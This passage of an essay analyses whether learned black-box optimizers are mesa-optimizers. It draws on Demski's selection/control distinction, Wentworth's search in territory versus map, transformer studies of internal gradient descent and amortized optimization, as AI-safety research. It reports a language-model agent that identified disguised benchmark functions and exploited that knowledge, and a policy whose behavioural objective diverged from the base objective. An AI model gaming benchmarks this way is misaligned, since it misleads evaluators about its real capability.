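A *selection* process, such as simulated annealing (Demski's example), can construct any option in its search space, get direct feedback on how good it is, and then try again. Earlier choices don't change how good later options are, and only the final output counts. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to turn sensor readings into steering as it flies and can't try several routes and keep the best, so every decision counts. Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection and excluding control, and doubts that this was the right choice, since plants and guided missiles can reach difficult targets without comparing options.

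The query loop looks like selection because every point stays available and its value doesn't depend on when the optimizer tries it. But Demski points out that a powerful search algorithm must also choose well what to evaluate next, and that this choice is itself a control problem. Each evaluation uses resources and can't be undone, and the aim is to reach the target quickly. The process that chooses the next point might use a model of the landscape (how the values vary across the space) and might search that model to plan its choice, but it might do neither.

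Golden-section search chooses its next query with a formula, while Bayesian optimization chooses it with a further search. In the comments, Demski names Bayesian optimization as the field that studies search with explicit reasoning about the next query. He says that most algorithms avoid this further search because planning how to search usually uses more resources than it saves, though it can be worthwhile when evaluations are resource-intensive. The recurrent network of Chen and colleagues also chooses its next query, but nobody specified how, so it is uncertain whether the network searches internally or applies a learned heuristic.

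Bayesian optimization usually doesn't plan fully across queries. Demski distinguishes the query that would reveal the most in the long run from the one that would reveal the most right now. Expected improvement measures only the immediate gain from the next query. A network trained on whole runs could learn to make queries that help several steps later without planning ahead during the run.

Whether the query loop counts as selection can depend on how the run is scored. Demski classes bandit problems as control, even though each option stays equally good apart from noise, because the player actually receives every payout along the way. By that test, the networks trained on the sum of all their values faced a control problem. A user who cares only about the best value found is using the same networks for selection, even though the weights and queries are identical.

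Demski nearly accepts this, suggesting that the distinction may be between kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. One commenter goes further and describes recognizing a mesa-optimizer as taking a stance. The commenter says that a network's neurons don't come with labels such as "planning algorithm", and that the same neurons may have several useful descriptions, some in terms of goals and search and others in terms of rote behaviour.

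This seems right for the query loop but less convincing for within-step search, at least in ordinary programs. Whether Spearmint scores a thousand untried points before each query is a fact about the computation and doesn't depend on anyone's stance. In a trained network, the computation may be much harder to divide up, and the commenter could be right that there is a continuum between the clear cases.

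Demski had written that a search process turns into pure control as evaluations take more resources. Another commenter thought this was backwards, because people search when they can't do control theory. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, nobody needs to try different heating schedules, because the best policy is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. The commenter compared search to approximating an integral by adding up trapezoids, and control theory to solving the integral exactly. Demski answered that search is still extremely useful in chess, even though the rules are perfectly known.

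Black-box optimizers can choose each query by rule or by search. For functions with one valley, Kiefer's analysis settled in advance where to query, so there is no need to search between queries. Programmers have no comparable formula for a bumpy function of six variables, so they search a surrogate instead. A trained network might also search, or it might have learned a good rule that no one has written down.

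In the same discussion, Demski uses *mesa-controller* for a learned model that steers towards a goal without internal selection. It might still contain a world model and a representation of its target, like a missile that tracks its target and steers by formula. A later forum post, *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers*, classifies models slightly differently, grouping together all those that accomplish goals in the world, with or without internal search, and treating mesa-optimizers as the subset that search explicitly. A network that had learned golden-section search would be a mesa-controller in Demski's terms and would fall outside that subset.

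A co-author of the 2019 paper explained in the comments why it focused on selection. Given a very different input, a system that selects will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument. They added that harm ultimately comes from behaviour, but that they and their colleagues had been unable to find a purely behavioural distinction.

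Golden-section search partly supports the argument. On a function with two valleys, it keeps discarding intervals by the same comparison and can end up in the wrong valley. But a Bayesian optimizer with a badly wrong length scale will also search poorly, because the score it maximizes will be misleading.

### Search in the territory and search in the map

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) proposes a related distinction that is easier to apply to black-box optimization. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the one closest in mass to a reference weight without going over. They could compare the rocks with the reference one at a time on a balance scale, discard any that are heavier, and keep the heaviest of the rest. Or they could weigh all the rocks first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons there. Wentworth calls the first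 method search in the territory and the second search in the map, though both can use the same algorithm.

The same is true of golden-section search. When it queries the real function, it searches across queries. But a programmer could also run identical code on a surrogate, evaluating the surrogate at ten points and then querying the real function once, at the point the search settled on. The code would then be doing within-step search. So recognizing a familiar search routine in a network's weights would not be enough to tell which kind of search the network does. Researchers would also have to trace whether the compared values come from the function or from the network's own estimates.

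Wentworth thinks the distinction between search in the territory and search in a map is usually the right way to understand the difference between selection and control. But the query loop is selection by Demski's criteria, because it tries explicit options and compares them, while Wentworth's criteria class it as search in the territory, along with thermostats and water flowing downhill. Wentworth's distinction is more useful here because it depends on where the values come from.

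It also makes the trade-offs clearer. Searching the spreadsheet relies on extra assumptions that could be false, such as a properly calibrated scale and error-free copying, while searching with the balance relies only on the balance. But a map can serve many tasks, including ones nobody had thought of when they made it. Golden-section search assumes only that the function has a single valley, but its interval is useless for any question other than where the minimum is. Bayesian optimization needs a kernel that suits the function, but its surrogate can be used to answer questions about every point.

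Several commenters weren't satisfied with the distinction:

- One was not convinced that it exists. The same information is present either way, they argued, and only the place of storage differs. A map is also a physical thing in the world.
- Another thought that search in the territory and search in the map differ in degree, not in kind.
- A third complained that Wentworth never says what "search" means, and suggested that even a thermostat could be searching a map, just a very abstract one.
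- A fourth pointed out that most optimization goes back and forth between a model and the world, and that Wentworth leaves out the cost of samples.

Counting queries largely answers the objection about storage. In black-box optimization, comparing two points on the real function uses queries, whereas comparing them in a surrogate uses none. This difference is measurable, so it is real even if both kinds of comparison are physical processes.

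The objection about degree is harder to answer. The interval in golden-section search is already a small map of where the minimum can be. This case is still clear, because the rule doesn't assign values to points inside the interval or compare them. But a network might hold rough estimates for three regions and output a point that leans towards the most promising one, without representing three separate candidates. It is hard to say whether that would be a comparison, and training could easily produce such a network.

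### Where the system ends

The 2019 definition requires the search to be internal, so whether a learned optimizer meets it depends on what counts as the system. The system could be the network alone during one step, the network and its stored history, or the network, its history and the function being optimized. The table applies each of these options to two hand-written methods, with the rule or program in place of the network.

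| What the system includes | Golden-section search | Bayesian optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule alone, for one step | No search: it compares two known values and does some arithmetic | Searches the surrogate |
| The rule and the history | Compares tried points internally, but their scores come from outside | Searches the surrogate |
| The rule, the history and the function | Searches, with the function as its objective | Searches both the surrogate and the function |

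The choice between the top two rows can depend on incidental engineering details. For example, a recurrent network and a transformer could both carry out golden-section search and issue exactly the same queries. The recurrent network would keep the interval in its hidden state, while the transformer would recompute it at every step from the full list of past queries. It would be strange to say that only the recurrent network compares points internally just because the transformer's programmers keep that list in a separate file.

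A practical reason to include the history as well is that a recurrent network could keep a shortlist of promising untried points in its hidden state and revise it over several steps. Someone who examined each step in isolation might see only a small update and miss the comparison among those points.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) counts a system as an optimizer only if it explicitly represents its objective. Golden-section search doesn't meet this definition even when the query history is included in the system, because only the function evaluates points, and the function is still outside the system.

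If the boundary includes the function, the whole query loop is internal and almost everything counts as an optimizer. A program that queries random points and remembers the best one would count, and so would the black-box function combined with an enormous table of Spearmint's recorded queries. We would learn nothing about what training had produced by calling a system an optimizer in this sense. The objective would also be the function the user supplied, so there would be no learned objective to worry about.

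Chen and colleagues put the function inside a larger computation during training so that gradients could pass through it. After training, though, the function might be a laboratory measurement of an antibody, and such a measurement would be hard to consider part of the network.

Commenters on Demski's essay disagreed about a version of this problem. One suggested that internal search is a special case of external optimization, the process of reliably pushing some part of the world towards a target. Another replied that this works only if one redraws the boundary of the system, because a search over an inaccurate model may not optimize anything outside that model. For example, a Bayesian optimizer with a very poor surrogate can find the exact peak of its acquisition function and still query one useless point after another. By contrast, golden-section search does no internal search but gets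 excellent results on the functions it suits.

The best boundary for this question therefore includes the network and its history but excludes the function. The answer then depends on whether the network compares points it has not yet tried.

### Agents that write their search down

When a recurrent network or transformer outputs a point directly, any such comparison is hidden in its activations. Language-model agents can do some of it visibly. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) connected an agent called Sara to lenz, a Bayesian optimization toolkit. They built Sara themselves and ran it on Claude Opus 4.8 in most of their experiments.

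Their formal description separates the query loop from the work inside a step. One counter, $t$, counts evaluations of the real function. Between two evaluations the agent takes some number $k_t$ of computational actions, and only then commits to a query or stops:

$$a_t^{(0)}, \dots, a_t^{(k_t - 1)} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{comp}}, \qquad a_t^{(k_t)} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{eval}} \cup \{\text{stop}\}.$$

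The computational actions include asking the surrogate for predictions, scoring a list of candidates with an acquisition function, requesting suggestions, and narrowing the region to search. They use tokens and computing time but no queries. If the agent requests one suggestion per step and always accepts it, the result is standard Bayesian optimization. If it takes no computational actions, the language model names the next point directly. An appendix describes how one could train such an agent with an objective that rewards the final solution and penalizes both evaluations and computation. This objective expresses Demski's control problem in mathematical form.

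On test functions with no description of the problem, the agent did about as well as Ax, an established Bayesian optimization package. On the six-dimensional Hartmann function, the median final regret after 100 evaluations was 0.011 for the agent and 0.012 for Ax. LLAMBO, a method that shows a language model the past evaluations and asks it directly for the next point, ended at 1.08, only slightly better than the 1.22 from points spread evenly over the space.

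The surrogate does not explain all of this gap. Brunzema and colleagues also tested the agent with lenz's predictions and suggestions hidden, so that it had only a command line for writing its own code, and this version also beat LLAMBO. They attribute this to the agent's ability to reason across trials. The surrogate clearly helped on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process in 4 to 16 dimensions, where the full system did substantially better than the command-line version.

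In the command-line runs, the agent chose its own methods, and researchers could read them. In some runs it optimized one variable at a time, which is a search in the query loop with no surrogate. In others it fitted a quadratic curve to each variable and combined their minima into a single step. This uses a surrogate but produces only one candidate, like parabolic interpolation. On a constrained version of the Hartmann function, it sometimes wrote a Gaussian process and a complete Bayesian optimization loop in plain Python, including the linear algebra, because it had no numerical libraries.

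The command-line agent also took a shortcut that involves neither kind of search: it recognized the test functions. Brunzema and colleagues had renamed the parameters and moved the minimum of each standard function, but the agent still explicitly identified the function in 4 of 10 runs on Hartmann and in all 10 on the ten-dimensional Ackley function. It then used what it knew about the function's shape and converged considerably faster. The recognition is visible in the transcripts of these runs but would be very hard to detect from the queries alone.

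Whether these agents search internally depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. When an agent writes and runs a Gaussian process, a Python interpreter compares the candidates. This search is external to the language model's network, which only wrote the program, but internal to the system if that includes the agent's tools. In that larger system, a reader can inspect the search's candidates, scores and surrogate. The model wrote the search procedure during the run; it was neither written by a programmer nor put directly into the weights by gradient descent.

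The log records which commands the agent issued and in what order, but Brunzema and colleagues note that it doesn't show why the agent chose them. Although the instructions require the agent to state its reasons before each query, nobody has decoded the forward passes that produce those reasons and the choice to accept or override a suggestion.

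## The represented objective: what the network could be scoring

A network that compares untried points before a query needs a score to compare them by. The function returns a value only after the query, so the network must compute the score from the history.

### Four candidates

Four quantities could play this role, at least in part:

- **Predicted value.** This is an estimate of $f(x)$ at an untried point, like the mean $\mu(x)$ of a Gaussian process surrogate. A network using it would query wherever it expects the lowest value.
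- **Best value so far.** This is the single number $f_{\text{best}} = \min_{i<t} f(x_i)$. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't rank untried points by itself, but other scores use it as a reference level.
- **Acquisition score.** This is a score such as expected improvement, which usually depends on both the predicted value and its uncertainty.
- **Expected future regret.** This is the total regret the network can expect over the rest of the run if it queries $x$ now and chooses its later queries in its usual way:

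$$R_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t}^{T} \left(f(x_s) - f(x^*)\right) \;\middle|\; x_t = x,\ \text{history}\right].$$

These scores can rank the same candidates differently. In the earlier example of expected improvement, the best value so far was 1.0, candidate A had a predicted value of 1.1 with standard deviation 0.5, and candidate B had a predicted value of 0.9 with standard deviation 0.05. Suppose the two values are independent, there is no noise, and the optimizer can query only A, B and the best point so far, with repeats allowed. The table uses the expected sum of the remaining values in place of future regret because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the choice.

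| Score | A | B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted value (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Expected improvement (higher is better) | 0.153 | 0.100 | A |
| Expected sum, one query left (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Expected sum, two queries left | 1.88 | 1.80 | B |
| Expected sum, three queries left | 2.67 | 2.70 | A |

With three queries left, A becomes worth the risk because the optimizer can return to it if the result is good and switch to B if it isn't. A network would have to track how many queries remain if it scored points by expected future regret, but not if it scored them by expected improvement.

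### Explicit or merely recoverable

It is easy to find a score that fits an optimizer's behaviour. If an observer gives 1 to whichever point the optimizer queried and 0 to every other point, the optimizer has maximized that score. Less trivial scores can fit too. An observer who fits a Gaussian process to a run of golden-section search might find that many of its queries had high expected improvement, even though the search doesn't compute expected improvement and keeps only an interval and one or two function values.

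Looking inside the network doesn't completely solve this problem. A transformer takes the whole history as input, and expected improvement is a function of the history and the candidate point. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore compute expected improvement from the transformer's activations even if the transformer never computed it.

A network can reasonably be said to represent an objective explicitly if it computes scores for at least two possible queries, its later layers use those scores, and the query it chooses depends on which score is better. Changing only the scores should then change the query accordingly. Spearmint easily meets these conditions, since editing the line of code that computes expected improvement changes its queries.

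The standard needs to be looser for a network that improves a single rough guess from layer to layer. Such a network could need only the slope of a score, which gives the direction of improvement, and never compute the score itself. It is debatable whether a slope counts as an explicitly represented objective, but the network would at least have to use it to update the guess.

Finding that a network stores the best value so far would be much weaker evidence that it scores untried points. Golden-section search also stores this value, because the tried point inside its interval is always the best one yet, but it never scores an untried point.

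### Three training losses and how they changed exploration

One might hope to learn a network's internal score from the loss used to train it. Chen and colleagues provide a good test, because they trained the same kind of recurrent network on three different losses. The first was the sum of all the values the network obtained, $L_{\text{sum}}$. The second was based on expected improvement:

$$L_{\text{EI}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{EI}(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\right].$$

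During training, a Gaussian process computed how much improvement each query could be expected to bring, given the results before it. The third loss used the improvement that actually occurred:

$$L_{\text{OI}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left\{f(x_t) - \min_{i<t} f(x_i),\; 0\right\}\right].$$

A query that beats the best value so far lowers this loss by the size of the improvement, and any other query leaves it unchanged. (Chen and colleagues also tried a loss based on the upper confidence bound, an acquisition function that adds a bonus for uncertainty, but dropped it after it did worse than expected improvement in preliminary experiments.)

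In plots of their queries on a one-dimensional function, all the networks explored at first and later settled around one low region. The network trained on summed values explored less than the others and often missed the global minimum. The one trained on observed improvement kept exploring late in the run, and the one trained on expected improvement behaved most like Spearmint. On the standard benchmark functions, both improvement losses gave better results than the summed loss.

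The losses explain much of this. Under the summed loss, every bad query raises the total, so exploration helps only if it leads to values low enough to make up for the increase. Observed improvement doesn't penalize a bad query, except that the query could have been used elsewhere. The improvements in a run sum to the first value minus the lowest value found. Since every first query has the same expected value on functions drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian process, minimizing $L_{\text{OI}}$ amounts to minimizing the regret of the best point.

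None of this reveals what the networks compute before a query. A base objective scores whole runs, averaged over many training functions, and its only role is to select weights. A mesa-objective would score possible queries within a single run. The network trained on summed values might miss the global minimum for any of these reasons:

- It predicts values at several points and queries the lowest, without considering uncertainty.
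- It estimates expected future regret well, and correctly judges that more exploration usually isn't worth the cost.
- It follows a learned rule such as "after a low value, take a small step", and scores nothing.

Difficulties in training could also be responsible, since the summed loss is hard to optimize.

The two improvement losses show the gap between training loss and behaviour especially clearly, because they are nearly the same objective. Given the results so far, the average observed improvement from a query is by definition its expected improvement. So if the values are noise-free and the Gaussian process that computes EI is the one that generated the functions, $L_{\text{EI}}$ and $L_{\text{OI}}$ are equal for every setting of the weights, apart from how they treat the first query. Yet in the one-dimensional example, one of the networks explored for longer.

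The two networks probably explored differently because of how training went. A query that fails to beat the best value contributes nothing to the gradient of the observed-improvement term, whereas expected improvement gives a smooth signal even for unsuccessful queries. The difference could also be due to chance, since it comes from one example and the two networks' benchmark results were very close. But if networks trained on essentially the same objective can explore differently, the objective doesn't determine even their behaviour, let alone their internal computations.

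Chen and colleagues describe the expected-improvement network as distilling an acquisition function, but the network may not contain one. The Gaussian process was part of the training program that scored the network's queries, and it is gone once training ends. The network may have learned to estimate expected improvement, or it may have learned heuristics that score well on it. Chen and colleagues report only queries and values, which are consistent with both possibilities.

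### Designs that leave part of the score in view

More of the score is visible in later systems because the network has a narrower task. The clearest case is *PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023), in which a transformer acts only as the surrogate. The table orders several designs by how much of the score is visible, from most to least.

| System | Predicted values | Score for each candidate | Choice of the best candidate |
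| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and colleagues | Network output | Formula in ordinary code | Ordinary code |
| *α-PFN* | No separate output | Network output | Ordinary code |
| Blumer and colleagues | Network output | Separate network output | Ordinary code |
| Chen and colleagues | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible, if it happens at all |

Müller and colleagues use a *prior-data fitted network* (PFN), a transformer trained on millions of small synthetic datasets. For each dataset, the training program hides some of the values, and the network has to predict them from the rest. Its loss is

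$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\right],$$

which is low when the network assigns high probability to the hidden value. A network that minimizes this loss approximates Bayesian prediction for whatever distribution produced the datasets. When the datasets came from a simple Gaussian process, the trained network's predictions almost exactly matched the correct ones.

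The network outputs a probability for each of many ranges of values, and ordinary code uses these probabilities to calculate expected improvement exactly. To choose a query, the code scores 100,000 random candidates and the points already tried, then improves the best 100 by following gradients through the network.

Researchers can inspect the predicted values, the score and the candidates here. The transformer also can't compare candidates itself. Müller and colleagues designed its attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, so that the prediction for each candidate depends on the history but not on the other candidates. The prediction is therefore the same whatever else is on the list.

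Replacing the Gaussian process with a network made little difference to the results. Müller and colleagues tested both on synthetic problems with three different numbers of inputs, using 1,000 problems for each number and 50 evaluations per problem. On two-input problems, the network won 154 times, the Gaussian process won 144 times, and they tied 702 times. As with Spearmint, people wrote the search, and training produced only the predictions it uses.

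Müller and colleagues also trained a network to output a more demanding score, the knowledge gradient. This measures how much a query is expected to improve the best predicted value anywhere in the space:

$$\alpha_{\text{KG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\tau(D \cup \{(x,y)\}) - \tau(D)\right], \qquad \tau(D) = \max_{x'} \mathbb{E}[y \mid x', D].$$

(The goal is to maximize, so higher values are better.) The definition involves a search, because finding $\tau$ means searching the whole space for the highest prediction, and a direct calculation would repeat this for every possible result $y$. The trained network instead estimates the score in one forward pass. A network can therefore output a quantity whose definition includes a maximum without carrying out the search that the definition describes.

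*α-PFN* extends this idea to entropy search, a family of acquisition functions that measure how much a query would reveal about the optimum. If $I$ is some fact about the optimum, such as its location, its value or both, the score is

$$\alpha(x) = H\big(p(y \mid D, x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_I\left[H\big(p(y \mid D, x, I)\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high if knowing the optimum would make the result at $x$ much easier to predict. By the symmetry of information, seeing the result at $x$ would then reveal a lot about the optimum.

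Standard methods estimate the average over $I$ by drawing many random functions from the surrogate and finding the optimum of each. α-PFN does this work before deployment. Its training used 90 million synthetic functions, and finding their approximate optima took about 40,000 hours of processor time. A first network learns to predict values with or without information about the optimum. The difference in entropy between its two predictions is the training target for a second network, which doesn't receive that information. The second network therefore learns the distribution of possible information gains, and the mean of that distribution is the acquisition score.

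After training, the second network scores candidates on its own, and ordinary code searches for the highest score using 128 random starting candidates and 10 restarts. This made optimization 1.6 to 72 times faster than with the standard approximations, with similar results on many tasks.

The score is as visible as in Müller and colleagues' system, but the second network outputs no predicted values and may not compute any. A query at a point that is almost certainly poor can score highly if the result would rule out a large region, so the score doesn't estimate how good a point is. If a recurrent network had learned a score like this, a researcher looking for predicted values inside it would find no objective and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compare points.

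One version of Geminiani and Klein's candidate-ranking transformer receives a fixed surrogate's predictions as additional input, so it learns only how to use them to choose a candidate. Another version has no surrogate, and any predictions it makes are hidden in its layers.

### Does the policy use the predictions?

Blumer and colleagues trained a transformer that both predicts values and chooses queries. It works on problems where every candidate comes with an easily obtained but unreliable hint. In one test, the goal is a wing shape with a high ratio of lift to drag, and the hint is the lift alone. Lift is a useful hint at first but is misleading at steep angles, where drag rises sharply.

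The transformer processes the history, the candidates and the hints together. Two small networks, called heads, then take its internal representation of each candidate as input. The inference head outputs a probability distribution over the candidate's value. The policy head outputs a single number, and at test time the program queries the candidate with the highest number. Unlike in Müller and colleagues' system, the candidates attend to each other, so the number for one candidate can depend on the rest of the list.

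Blumer and colleagues first trained the system on prediction alone. They then trained both heads together, rewarding the policy for each improvement over the best value found so far. They call the predictive component an auxiliary training signal and say its predictions help with interpretability.

The policy head takes as input the shared description of each candidate, not the inference head's output, so deleting the inference head after training would leave every query unchanged. This rules out the simplest way the predictions could explain the policy's choices, which is that the policy head uses them directly.

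Training on prediction shaped the shared layers, which must contain enough information to predict each candidate's value. The policy head may still use that information, combining it into something like expected improvement. Or it may rely on other features that helped earn rewards, such as a candidate's distance from the best point so far, in which case the predictions would be accurate but irrelevant to the choice.

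Blumer and colleagues also ran the system without its policy head, choosing queries by applying standard acquisition functions to the inference head's predictions and adjusting for the hints with a fixed formula. Averaged over 13 test functions with one kind of hint, the cumulative regret was 2.55 for the policy, 2.66 with the upper confidence bound and 2.77 with expected improvement. We would expect similar scores if the policy had learned an acquisition function over the predictions. But two competent methods with the same information can also do about equally well for different reasons, so these results don't settle whether the policy learned one.

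Another measurement tracks how many of the policy's top five candidates are also among the five with the best hints. The overlap stayed nearly complete when the hint was a less accurate estimate of the true objective, but it collapsed within a few queries when the hint was lift alone. The policy clearly responds to evidence that a hint is misleading, though the measurement can't show which internal score changes. To find out, researchers would have to alter the part of the shared description that carries the predictions and see whether the query changes.

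One ablation illustrates why the internal score matters. Blumer and colleagues trained a version on hints derived from the full objective. Even with the usual distortions added, these hints were much more reliable than those in their standard training. This version did well when the test hint was reliable. But on the wing problem with lift as the hint, its cumulative regret was 24.6, compared with 5.2 for a similar version trained on less informative hints, 12.7 for random search, and 24.2 for simply following the hints.

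The overtrusting policy behaved almost exactly as if the hint were its objective. In the terms of the 2019 paper, this is a behavioral objective that matched the base objective in training but diverged from it in a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this kind of failure, but it doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, since a fixed rule that gives the hint a large weight would fail in the same way.

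### Transformers that fit a model inside the forward pass

The best-known evidence of an objective inside a trained transformer comes from prediction, not black-box optimization. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case, each element is a list of numbers $s_t$, and a hidden matrix $W^*$ turns it into the next one, with some noise:

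$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the network can't memorize the answer. It has to work out from the sequence so far how this particular system behaves. A statistician would do this by choosing the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes the squared prediction error on the elements already seen:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\|^2.$$

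Von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis was that the transformer does something similar in its forward pass, reducing $L_t$ by gradient-based steps. They call $L_t$ the mesa-objective. The simplest version has a single step. If $\Phi$ starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, the prediction for the next element is

$$\Phi_1 s_t = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1} \left( s_{t'}^\top s_t \right).$$

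The method measures how similar the current element is to each earlier one, then adds up what followed each earlier element, weighted by that similarity. A layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, can compute this kind of sum, so one layer can perform one gradient step without storing $\Phi$.

The evidence that trained networks do this is strongest for a single linear layer. Its weights had the predicted pattern, and its error converged to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting point. When von Oswald and colleagues let the step size and starting matrix vary, the formula fitted the layer's outputs perfectly.

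In deeper networks, repeating the one-step layer gives a biased and probably slower method, so von Oswald and colleagues worked out an alternative. Its layers first transform the input to make the problem easier, and a single gradient step then comes close to the best possible $\Phi$. Six-layer linear networks had almost the same error as six rounds of this algorithm. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network. Linear decoders could also read both the next element and the transformed input from the activations, more accurately in later layers.

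Standard transformers gave similar results. Their first layer learned to join each element to the one before it, which assembles the pairs that $L_t$ needs. For long enough elements, von Oswald and colleagues could replace any single attention layer after the first with a linear one, with little change in error. This counts against the rival explanation that the network finds the most similar earlier element and copies whatever followed it, because that method needs sharply selective attention. The method also gets much worse as the elements get longer.

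Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained networks a different task, a list of inputs and answers in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks improved with more examples, but their error rose briefly first. Under the proposed mechanism, this happens because the first layer joins every neighbouring pair, including each answer with the unrelated input that follows it, so the internal fit includes false examples. Ordinary least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs showed the same temporary rise.

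The evidence for deep networks warrants caution because it consists mostly of matching error curves and successful decoding, and different algorithms can produce both. Von Oswald and colleagues compressed each attention head of their deep linear networks from 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no loss, but they found the compressed formula hard to interpret as optimization. They also say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

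*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the distribution of each sequence's first element meets a certain condition. The trained network recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition, so a network can take a gradient step on an internal objective and still predict poorly.

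It is also debatable whether the network explicitly represents its objective. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, a workshop version of the work by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, describes mesa-optimization as constructing an internal learning objective and then solving it by optimization. In the one-layer case, the objective is present only as a set of paired examples and a rule for using them. The layer never computes the number $L_t(\Phi)$ or compares two values of $\Phi$, and its calculation is equally well described as a weighted sum of past elements. Calling this optimization seems generous for one layer, but it is more reasonable for deep networks, where successive layers bring the prediction closer to the least-squares answer.

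### Fitting a model and choosing a point

Even if the interpretation is entirely correct, these transformers don't search for anything to query. They predict a sequence that continues in the same way whatever they output. A black-box optimizer has two different problems to solve. One is to fit a model $g_\Phi$ to the history:

$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_{\Phi} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y_i - g_\Phi(x_i)\right)^2.$$

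The other is to choose the next point with an acquisition function $a$:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x \in X} a(x; \hat\Phi).$$

In the first problem, the candidates are models with different parameters, each scored by how badly it fits a fixed set of queries and values. In the second, the model is fixed and the candidates are possible queries, scored by how useful each would be. Applied to an optimizer's queries, the 2019 definition of within-step search would refer to the second problem.

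A network can use optimization to fit a model of the function or to choose the next query, without using it for both. A network doing successive parabolic interpolation could fit its parabola by gradient steps, as von Oswald and colleagues describe, and then calculate the next query directly. Its internal objective would be the squared error, and it would never score a possible query. Another network could search over queries without fitting a model. It could predict the value at each of a hundred points with a fixed weighted average of past results, then query the point with the lowest prediction.

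Von Oswald and colleagues' results make it plausible that a transformer trained as a surrogate fits its predictions in a similar way, at least for simple functions. They are much weaker evidence that a network trained to output queries compares possible queries. Fitting a model and improving a query could look alike in the weights, because a layer that reduces a model's error and a layer that moves a point towards a better score both add a small correction to a running estimate. A researcher who found such layers in a learned optimizer would still have to determine whether the estimate was a model of the function or the next query.

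## Amortized heuristics: computing the next query without comparing candidates

A network can also turn the history into a query without scoring any possible queries. This is *amortized computation*, in which a mapping learned in training produces the answer directly, instead of a new search for each problem. It is called amortized because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and is spread over all the later problems that benefit from it.

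Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers a family of problems that share an objective $g$ but differ in a context $c$:

$$u^*(c) \in \arg\min_u g(u; c).$$

For a robot, $c$ might be the current position of its joints and $u$ the forces to apply. A *fully amortized* model maps the context to a solution without accessing $g$. A *semi-amortized* model also accesses $g$, typically over several rounds. In one of Amos's examples, a network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them equally well from scratch took 8 seconds.

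Both labels apply to a learned black-box optimizer, at different levels. Over a whole run, the objective is $f$, and the optimizer accesses it at every query, so it is semi-amortized. Within one step, the problem is to choose a query given the history $D_t$. Bayesian optimization searches for the peak of an acquisition function $a$, while a fully amortized model evaluates a learned map $\pi_\theta$:

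$$\text{search: } x_{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} a(x; D_t), \qquad \text{learned map: } x_{t+1} = \pi_\theta(D_t).$$

Training finds weights $\theta$ that give good queries for many histories, and using the optimizer only means evaluating the map.

However, Amos's definition depends on what a model can access, not on what its layers compute. A network with no access to an acquisition function could still construct its own score and search for the query that maximizes it during the forward pass. Such a network would be fully amortized in Amos's sense but still do within-step search.

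Amos also distinguishes two kinds of training loss. An objective-based loss scores the model's answer by the objective itself, as when Chen and colleagues trained on the function's values. A regression-based loss measures the distance to a solution that another method has already found, for example

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_c \left\| u^*(c) - \hat u_\theta(c) \right\|^2.$$

Regression suits *distillation*, which means training a network to reproduce an existing algorithm's outputs, but it can fail when a problem has several solutions. Suppose an acquisition function has two equally high peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and a search program picks each of them half the time. A network trained on squared error minimizes its expected loss by outputting 0.5, which the program would never choose and which may be useless as a query. A network that outputs a probability distribution avoids this,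 since it can put half the probability on each peak.

### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) applies this vocabulary to AI safety. A direct optimizer computes its answer to each new problem from scratch, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves before each turn. An amortized optimizer applies a function fitted to earlier problems and their solutions. The chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized player would have to train on millions of games.

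Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to behave differently in new situations. A direct optimizer with enough time can search much further and do things quite unlike its past behaviour. An amortized one depends on how well its function generalizes, so its behaviour should stay closer to the training data. Similarly, in black-box optimization, Spearmint could use an extra minute to score more candidates, but a network's forward pass has a fixed number of steps. Many systems combine the two approaches. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses a network's suggestions to guide its tree search.

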